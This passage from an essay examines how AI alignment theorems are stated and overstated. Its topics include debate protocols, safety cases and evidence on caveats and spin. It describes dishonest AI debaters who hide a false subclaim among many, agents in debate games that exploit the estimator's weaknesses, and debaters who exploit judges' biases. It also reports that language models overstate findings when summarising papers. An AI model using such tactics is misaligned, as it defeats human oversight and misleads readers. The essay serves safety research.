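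The introduction to Pérez-Acle's paper has a list headed "What This Paper Does—and Does Not—Claim". In it, Pérez-Acle disclaims the conclusions that deployed agents fail, that the theorems give any probability of harm, and that gatekeeping is hopeless. Alongside the last disclaimer, Pérez-Acle gives a positive result: a gatekeeper can sometimes use a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, as long as it may decide either way on the remaining programs. According to the abstract, simulations on 2.2 million random programs showed that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

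That last phrase needs some care, because an AI assistant doesn't write programs at random, and one trying to get past the gatekeeper would look for the awkward cases. The simulations also include programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper, which matter more if the system might be hostile. The paper leaves open the linking assumption about how often real assistants write such programs.

Gumbau Mezquita uses closely related mathematics to make a much larger claim. Rice's theorem says that no single algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that evaluating any such alignment property "of a Turing-complete AGI is undecidable". But undecidability applies to an infinite collection of questions, so it doesn't stop someone from proving that one particular program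 is safe, as people routinely do for simple programs.

The same change of quantifier occurs when the paper discusses systems that rewrite themselves. According to the abstract, lasting certification is possible "only for systems that have stopped evolving semantically", that is, systems whose behaviour no longer changes. But a program could replace itself every day with a new version, where version n prints the number n and stops. Its behaviour would change every day, and anybody could still prove that it will never print a negative number.

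Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges the distinction, writing in the introduction that a general AI can be verified "for one fixed structure at one instant" and that the obstacle is extending the certificate to whatever comes next. The self-replacing counter shows that this extension is sometimes easy. Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether it is possible for a powerful AI.

### What a capable agent must have learned

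Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its abstract claims that "any agent" that can generalise to "multi-step" goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The paper defines this world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

The theorem has these conditions:

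- the environment has finitely many states, and its rules never change;
- the agent can get from any state to any other, and sees the current state in full;
- the agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances;
- for every goal made of up to n steps, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent.

The proof puts either-or goals to the agent. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. One can ask the agent to arrange either that the door opens in at most 30 of the next 100 presses or that it opens in more than 30, and its choice reveals roughly which is more likely. Repeating this with different cut-offs pins down the probability. If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

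√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent and a door that opens half the time, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1 with goals of 51 steps. With goals of three steps the limit is 0.5, which any guess would meet without looking at the agent, because no probability is more than 0.5 away from one half. So the theorem gives no information about such a door when the agent can handle only two or three steps, although the abstract's "multi-step" would include that agent.

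Rare events are a more serious gap, because they are often the ones that matter for safety. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, then with goals of 51 steps the estimate could be anywhere from zero to about seven in a thousand. Getting within 50% of the true value takes goals of about 8,000 steps. Richens and colleagues point out that agents needn't learn unlikely transitions, but their discussion of safety omits this exception and describes the theorem as a guarantee that people can extract "an accurate world model from any sufficiently capable model-free agent".

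In other ways the paper is a very good example of the practices. Its second theorem is a countermodel, which describes an agent that is perfect at goals due on the very next step and proves that its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. This shows that the result fails without the condition about longer goals. An experiment also tests a linking assumption. In a made-up environment with 20 states, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

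Richens and colleagues state clearly what their theorem does not show, but only near the end of the discussion. They explain that the theorem proves that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. They also say it is unclear what agents would have to learn in environments they can only partly see. A few paragraphs earlier, though, they suggest that the theorem could "explain away" several theories of how mental abilities evolved in nature, where no animal sees its whole environment.

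Because the earlier paper named its conditions, Cifuentes (2026) could remove two of them eight months later in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

### Debate and the claims around it

In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges the debate, which could let people supervise systems on questions too hard for them to judge directly. Earlier versions had a weakness called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a question into many smaller claims, one of them false, so that neither debater can find the false one. For example, a debater might claim that a large number has no factors in any of a thousand ranges. Both debaters can quickly test that a factor exists, but neither can tell which range it is in.

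In the new protocol, one system (Alice) breaks the question into subclaims and the other (Bob) gives each a probability. Alice then challenges one of Bob's probabilities as too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false, and Alice gains almost nothing by challenging any.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, once both players are close to their best strategies, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. The theorem has two main conditions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that comes up, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors about the evidence cause only proportionately small errors in the conclusion. They measure stability with a number, ρ, which is 4 in their example of a verdict on a drug that two-thirds of studies support.

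The abstract mentions stability but not the first condition, and neither the abstract nor the title conveys how demanding the conditions are. Each condition can fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, where d is the depth of the debate. With ε at 1%, ρ at 4 and a depth of 3, that is one question in 25,600, for a guaranteed accuracy of 95%. The abstract also says that the honest debater needs computing power "comparable" to the opponent's. The upper bound on Bob's computation contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and over ten billion for ten. The actual computation may be lower, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that q has to stay a small constant for the method to be practical.

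Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their introduction that stability is needed only for honest arguments to succeed. Without it, Bob can still keep a dishonest Alice's reward low, so the protocol becomes less useful without becoming unsafe. They note an exception when people rely on independent pieces of evidence to make arguments stable. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. They call the stability requirement a primary limitation of their work and say they are still trying to understand it.

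Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in their forum summary of *Prover-Estimator Debate* that the paper "does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice". Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work in a comment but called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and expected it to change, which it hasn't. Another commenter asked what happens if one player, Alice, knows where the flaw is and the other, Bob, doesn't. Irving replied that the proof assumes the two have similar abilities and know similar things, and that they had worked with this assumption for so long that they "failed to say the thing explicitly". The mathematics included the condition, as a set of functions that both players can use, but Irving put it into plain words only after an outsider asked.

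Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote out the target claim before the protocol was published. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this one, an AI agent does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection that is reset after each run of about 12 hours. The claim is that the agent won't cause unacceptable outcomes there, and it rests on four others:

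1. Training has brought the agent close to its best strategy in the debate game.
2. An agent playing that way makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training keeps the share of mistakes low while the agent is in use.
4. In this setting, that share of mistakes can't add up to a disaster.

The debate theorem supports only part of the second claim. The other claims are linking assumptions, which Buhl and colleagues break down further, listing the available evidence and the ways each could fail. They leave the evidence box blank where they have none, as for stability. They also describe a false argument that the protocol might miss, in which a debater changes a word's meaning between subclaims. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong case for alignment on this basis. No other paper in the sample states its assumptions so fully.

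### Do critics do any better?

Critics write out informal claims and give countermodels, the two rarest practices, more than authors do. Thorstad and Gallow wrote out the informal claims about power, and Shah and Thornley supplied the countermodels about coherence. This is partly because a critic needs a definite claim to attack, and a countermodel is one way to attack it. Critics also make the same kinds of mistake as authors. Thorstad restated one of Thornley's conditions in a weaker form, from which Thornley's theorem no longer follows.

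Gumbau Mezquita also criticizes a 2025 paper by Melo and colleagues, who argued that an AI guaranteed to halt on a finite domain can in principle be checked exhaustively, which avoids Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. But Melo and colleagues needed to check only one particular machine. The objection works if the AI might rewrite itself into any finite structure, which engineers could try to prevent.

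The debate protocol has also been tested in experiments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents in prover-estimator games, and the agents settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited weaknesses in the estimator. Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium "do not reliably translate" into what training reaches. This result counts against the first claim in the safety case, though it is consistent with the theorem, which describes players already near their best strategies. Buhl and colleagues had already said they were unsure whether ordinary training would reach such strategies. Applying Guan and Hou's result to the safety case also requires a linking assumption, that the agents in their experiments behave like the much more capable ones people would use.

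According to FAR.AI's report on the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judges. Irving had conceded this possibility in the forum thread the year before, when a commenter asked about judges who always find negative claims improbable.

Critics and alignment authors both have trouble stating a result's limits in the title. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) has a sweeping title, but its text accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable, and that the hardness results it relies on don't imply that "every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify". *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) names its two conditions in the title, so anyone who quotes the title also quotes them. The conditions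 are that training can make an output rarer but never impossible, and that the filters around the model have limited computing power.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, may be the most candid paper on either side. It tries to make precise the problem behind the exception about independent evidence. Its author begins by saying that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already flagged the problem, that the author doesn't work on debate, and that nobody who does has checked the argument.

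## Is there evidence that these practices work?

There is some evidence, but most of it comes from medicine and health journalism. It bears more on whether caveats make readers cautious than on whether they make readers better informed.

The practices could help in three ways. An author who writes out the target claim or looks for a countermodel may find a mistake. Readers may better understand what the theorem implies. Later accounts of the result, by journalists, other researchers or language models, may stay closer to the original. A practice can help in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a list of nineteen definitions might help its author notice an error but confuse nearly all readers.

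| Possible benefit | What would show it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The author finds a mistake | Authors who use the practice correct more claims or proofs than similar authors who don't | Authors say they found it useful |
| The reader understands the result better | Readers randomly given one of two versions differ in what they think follows | Readers say the researchers sounded cautious |
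| Later summaries stay accurate | Summaries of randomly altered originals differ in accuracy | One episode of good or bad coverage |

The press reports of the hallucination theorem belong in the bottom right-hand cell.

### Overstated abstracts

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment sound better than the results justify. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) collected cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose abstracts ended with a spun conclusion. They rewrote each abstract without the spin, then randomly assigned 150 clinicians to the original versions and 150 to the rewritten ones. The clinicians rated how beneficial the treatment was from 0 to 10.

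Those who read the spun version rated the treatment 0.71 points higher. The 95% confidence interval is 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice as large. They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous. Apparently they sensed a problem with the evidence but still thought better of the treatment. Someone reading about a power-seeking theorem could similarly doubt its assumptions but still remember the last sentence of the abstract.

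The effect was larger in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin in health news*, which tested news stories on 900 readers, 300 in each trial. Readers estimated how likely a treatment was to benefit patients, again from 0 to 10. For stories about preclinical studies, the average was 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without. For stories about early non-randomised trials, it was 7.6 with spin and 5.8 without. Both differences are about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a change of wording.

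An abstract that reports a proof about finite maps and ends by suggesting that advanced AI may seek power is structured much like a spun trial report, so I would expect it to have a similar effect on readers, though the size of that effect is unknown. Clinicians have read many trial reports and know what "not significant" means, while few readers of AI papers have as much practice with theorems. Even in medicine the evidence is thin. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a 2017 systematic review, covered 35 reports, only two of which examined effects on readers.

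### Caveats in news stories

These experiments removed an overstatement. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments on caveats, which qualify a strong sentence but leave it in place (*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*).

In the first, 83 people read nine short science stories and rated how confident the researchers were in their findings, from 0 to 100. Some stories had no caveat, some ended with a general caveat that more research was needed, and others also gave a specific reason, for example that a test of "mind reading" had captured only part of that ability. The general caveat lowered the ratings by about 14 points (0.90 standard deviations) and the specific one by about 19 (1.18 standard deviations). A separate group of 81 people found the stories equally interesting with and without caveats, and another 99 found them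 equally easy to understand.

The second experiment used nonsense caveats. After a story about testosterone and empathy, readers learned that "one caveat" was that testosterone also increased activity in a certain brain area. Although irrelevant to the conclusion, this caveat lowered perceived confidence by about 6 points (0.21 standard deviations). The same fact had no such effect when it was introduced as an exciting development. Bott and colleagues advise writers to include a caveat even if they fear most people won't understand it.

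Readers were responding partly to the word "caveat", so they can become more cautious about a study without learning which conclusion fails. The same could happen with theorems. Readers were never asked what the study did or didn't establish, which is what a statement of non-implications is meant to tell them. The closest evidence for such statements is that specific caveats did better than general ones, by 5 points.

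There are other limits on how far the large effects generalize. In the third experiment, which used complete press releases, the effect shrank to 0.36 standard deviations. Bott and colleagues also discarded answers from people who failed a memory check, 9% of the total in the first experiment, so the results describe people who were paying attention. The caveats came at the end of the stories, where people who read only the headline would not see them.

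A caveat's position may matter for attentive readers too. In older psychology experiments that Bott and colleagues describe, people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire and then that the closet was empty. Many still mentioned the cylinders when asked about the cause. Caveats worked better than that correction, but participants gave their ratings immediately after reading.

The fourth experiment tested whether caveats make a study get less attention. In a mock newsroom, 29 journalism students decided which of a set of press releases deserved a story. Adding a clear statement that the study couldn't show cause and effect made no detectable difference to their choices. When a caveat was present, 17 of the reasons they gave concerned caution or caveats and 306 concerned other things, such as novelty or the size of the audience. The participants were students rather than editors,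 and the experiment didn't test whether people would share the stories. On social media, people do seem to share messages about science less often when the messages express more uncertainty.

### Does the caution reach the next text?

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner et al., 2016) found caveats in only 14% of press releases that made causal claims from correlational research. Journalists covered 63% of the releases with a caveat and 47% of those without, so caveats did not seem to discourage coverage.

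*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on real news. Nine British press offices sent in health-related press releases before issuing them, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 of these to four groups. For one group, the researchers suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation. For another, they suggested an explicit sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant synonym swap. Press officers could refuse the suggestions, and they accepted 66 of the 111 sentences about causality.

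The researchers then coded 2,257 news items without knowing which group each came from. Headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had tried to align the press release with it and 52% when they hadn't. The explicit sentence appeared in 15% of the news from groups whose press releases were meant to include it and 10% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The effects were small partly because many control releases were already cautious and many press officers declined the changes.

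A second analysis compared press releases by their final content. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release did and 32% when it didn't. The explicit sentence appeared in 20% of news stories when the release contained it and 0% when it didn't. These gaps are much larger, but they are only correlations, because press officers who accept a cautious headline may differ in other ways from those who refuse. Still, journalists seem unlikely to include a caveat often if the press release omits it.

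Theorists are better placed than these researchers because they write their own abstracts and nobody can decline their caveats. But even when journalists had the explicit sentence, they left it out of four in five stories, whereas they kept cautious headlines more often. This suggests building the caution into the main claim, as the model statement for the corridor does, instead of relying on a separate sentence.

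### Summaries by language models

People now often first learn about a paper from a language model's description of it. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a summary as broader than the original if it left out a quantity (such as "75% of patients"), changed a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

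Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. Telling the model to avoid inaccuracies raised the number to 80. The same instruction raised DeepSeek's number from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with its number falling from 31 to 24.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries by experts. Their abstract overstates the result when it reports that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, because the figure behind that claim, 4.85, is a ratio of odds. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad generalisation, that ratio would put the models' share at about 68%, a little over twice as high.

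Only part of this carries over to theorems. Mathematicians already write in the present tense, so the finding about tense doesn't apply. But the models' most frequent change, dropping a quantity, is damaging for theorems. For example, "Most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid shutdown" loses its "most" when it is shortened to "optimal agents avoid shutdown".

Those ten models are now old. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five others, mostly small ones, on rewriting single sentences. The models changed how certain a scientific finding sounded in 37.5% to 64% of cases when paraphrasing it, and in up to 75% when rewriting it as newspaper copy. Most models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for sentences from radiology reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty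 of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Instructions in the prompt reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The measurements are noisy, since another language model judged the certainty and the 129 people who checked its judgments agreed only weakly with one another. But the direction of the error matters for theorems, because an abstract may pass through a model's summary, a blog post and another model's summary, and on this evidence each step is more likely to remove a "may" than to add one.

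The best evidence on current frontier models comes from a different task. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. On 40 questions from newly accepted papers, the models claimed 43 times that an existing paper fully or almost fully answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the same models checked the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

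So the models could usually identify what a paper established, but their ordinary answers still overstated it. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) found the same pattern in medicine. Language models were more influenced by spin in abstracts than clinicians and researchers were, and they repeated it in their plain-language summaries, although they could identify it when asked. For a theorem, a direct question ("Does the result show how a trained system will probably behave?") is therefore probably more reliable than a request for a summary. The wording of the abstract also matters more, because a model summarising an overstated abstract will probably repeat the overstatement.

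Language models may also be removing caution from the original papers. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging language fell by 22.8% in abstracts on machine learning and language processing after language models came into wide use, while assertive language held steady. Writing assistants that delete hedges could explain the drop, but so could changing fashions in academic writing.

### Do authors find mistakes?

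Case histories show that the practices can expose errors. Shah's example led Turner to correct his reading of his first theorem, and the toolkit that checked the boundaries of verified software could detect most of the known bugs. But researchers rarely write up a search for a countermodel that finds none, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often the effort helps. The cases also involve outsiders more often than authors checking their own work.

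In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4-based tool that compared authors' answers to the NeurIPS checklist with their papers. Authors made 234 submissions to the tool and returned 78 surveys afterwards. About 70% of those surveyed said they would change their paper or checklist in response.

Fourteen authors planned to improve the justifications in the checklist itself, and six planned to add details about experiments, datasets or computing. At most two mentioned improving the abstract or introduction, and at most two the discussion of limitations. In 39 of the 40 cases where authors submitted a paper twice, they had rewritten at least one justification, and more than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length. Goldberg and colleagues don't claim that the assistant caused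 any improvement. They had no comparison group, the authors had volunteered, and two authors complained that the assistant was bad at theory papers. The study also tested the assistant, so it doesn't show what the checklist achieves without it.

A randomised trial from biology is more discouraging. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* reports that the journal PLOS ONE requested a completed reporting checklist for 845 manuscripts on animal research and handled another 844 as usual. No manuscript in either group complied fully with the reporting guidelines. Full compliance was a strict standard, since the assessors checked 108 items, but when the items were considered separately, only one improved. Compliance on the details of how the animals were kept rose from 52% to 74%.

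Enforcement may improve reporting. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* cites evidence that reporting improved in ten Nature journals that made a checklist compulsory, compared with similar journals. It also examined three papers submitted with a checklist and found checklist answers that didn't match the text. One listed information that the guidelines ask for as "not relevant" or left it out.

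Requiring authors to discuss limitations can at least get them to write something. Two large conferences on language processing, ACL and EMNLP, have required a limitations section since late 2022. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) found that only 95 of the 15,944 papers accepted since then lacked one, and 50 of those discussed limitations elsewhere. To classify what the sections contain, they started with 18 categories of limitation and seven for other material, such as future work and the strengths of the method, and revised the list as they worked through the papers.

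These checklists mostly cover whether authors have reported something, which an assistant or an editor can verify. Whether a theorem supports the last sentence of the abstract is a matter of judgement, so I expect a checklist to help less with that.

Evidence on formal methods is just as scarce. Some researchers have proposed translating safety cases into symbolic logic so that a computer can check them. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) reviewed twenty such proposals. None offered substantial evidence of a benefit, and none showed that the errors a proof checker can catch are common in real safety arguments.

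The one proposal that tried to give evidence cited a review that found 45 flaws in three industrial safety arguments, including ambiguous wording, missing evidence and reasons that didn't support the claim. Graydon points out that a proof checker catches errors in the form of an argument, but none of the review's seven kinds of flaw is strictly of that type. In Graydon's example, a computer accepts that the Desert Bank is next to a river, because it is a bank and banks are next to rivers. Arguments that switch from the technical sense of "power" to the ordinary one have the same flaw.

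The review is eleven years old. AI provers have since made formal proofs far easier to write, but proof checkers still can't detect flaws of this kind.

### Tests that alignment could run

A modest first step would be to count how many papers citing the 2021 power-seeking theorem repeat its caution. Someone could draw ten at random from those published in 2025 and 2026, find each sentence that cites the theorem, and record whether it keeps the words "most" and "optimal", and whether the paper mentions anywhere that trained systems are rarely optimal. The works discussed in earlier sections can't serve as the sample because most are about the theorem, so their authors had reason to study its conditions.

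Ten papers would give only a rough answer. If two repeated the caution, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The count also couldn't show whether the caution had any effect, since authors who repeat it may be careful people who would have worked it out anyway. Comparing papers written before and after Turner added his disclaimers would come closer to showing an effect, but opinion in the field was also shifting over that period.

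An experiment on readers would be more informative and cheap to run. Half the participants would read the corridor result followed by "real systems may differ", and the other half would read it followed by the sentence explaining that four out of six is only a count of assignments. Everyone would then answer this question: if a company trains a hundred robots and puts them in this corridor, can you estimate from this result roughly how many will enter the room?

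If the specific sentence raised the share of correct answers from 40% to 60%, a test with about 190 readers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate Bott and colleagues paid, £1.30 for about nine minutes, that would cost roughly £250. The readers who matter most are researchers, journalists and government advisers, who would be harder to recruit than members of the public, but a result from the public would be better than none. Several language models could also summarise each version in one sentence.

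### What the practices cost

The most common drawback is probably boilerplate. If a nonsense caveat makes researchers sound more careful, then so does "our model is a simplification", and an author can get some credit for caution without ruling anything out. A compulsory section makes this more likely because authors have to put something in it. Readers who see the same paragraph in every paper will learn to skip it, and may then miss a caveat that matters.

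A disclaimer can also protect an author who overclaims, because the author can point to it when critics object while the title circulates without it. In the audit of ten alignment papers, Yao denied claiming impossibility in one place and asserted it in another. The clinicians who marked a trial down for rigour still rated its treatment more highly, which suggests that doubts about the evidence don't cancel a strong conclusion. None of these experiments tested whether being allowed a disclaimer leads authors to make stronger claims. Abstracts about AI are often too broad in any case. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts evaluating particular models draw conclusions about AI as a class.

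Too much hedging also misleads people. When Zyskind asked GPT-6 Astra for a yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the new research questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Most of the rest surrounded the right conclusion with remarks about how much related work existed. Other AI models that read the answers advised the researcher to explain what was new 84% of the time when the answer wasn't plain, and 23% of the time when it was. An author who adds too many qualifications to a sound theorem misleads readers in a similar way.

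Lack of space is a smaller problem. Five authors who used the NeurIPS assistant said that its advice was useful but wouldn't fit within the page limit. A hundred words on what a result doesn't show would displace other text, most likely from the introduction, which is often where the overstatement is.

It is hard to estimate how much time these practices take away from research. Graydon proposed timing volunteers as they formalise a safety argument, and testing whether managers and engineers can still read the result. A similar study would work for the practices here. Writing the sentence about the nearest stronger claim might take an hour once the author has thought of the claim, whereas a serious search for countermodels could take weeks and find none. That search may not be worth the time for a theorem that only other theorists will use, but it is worth it for one that people will cite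 to governments as a reason to build or not to build something.
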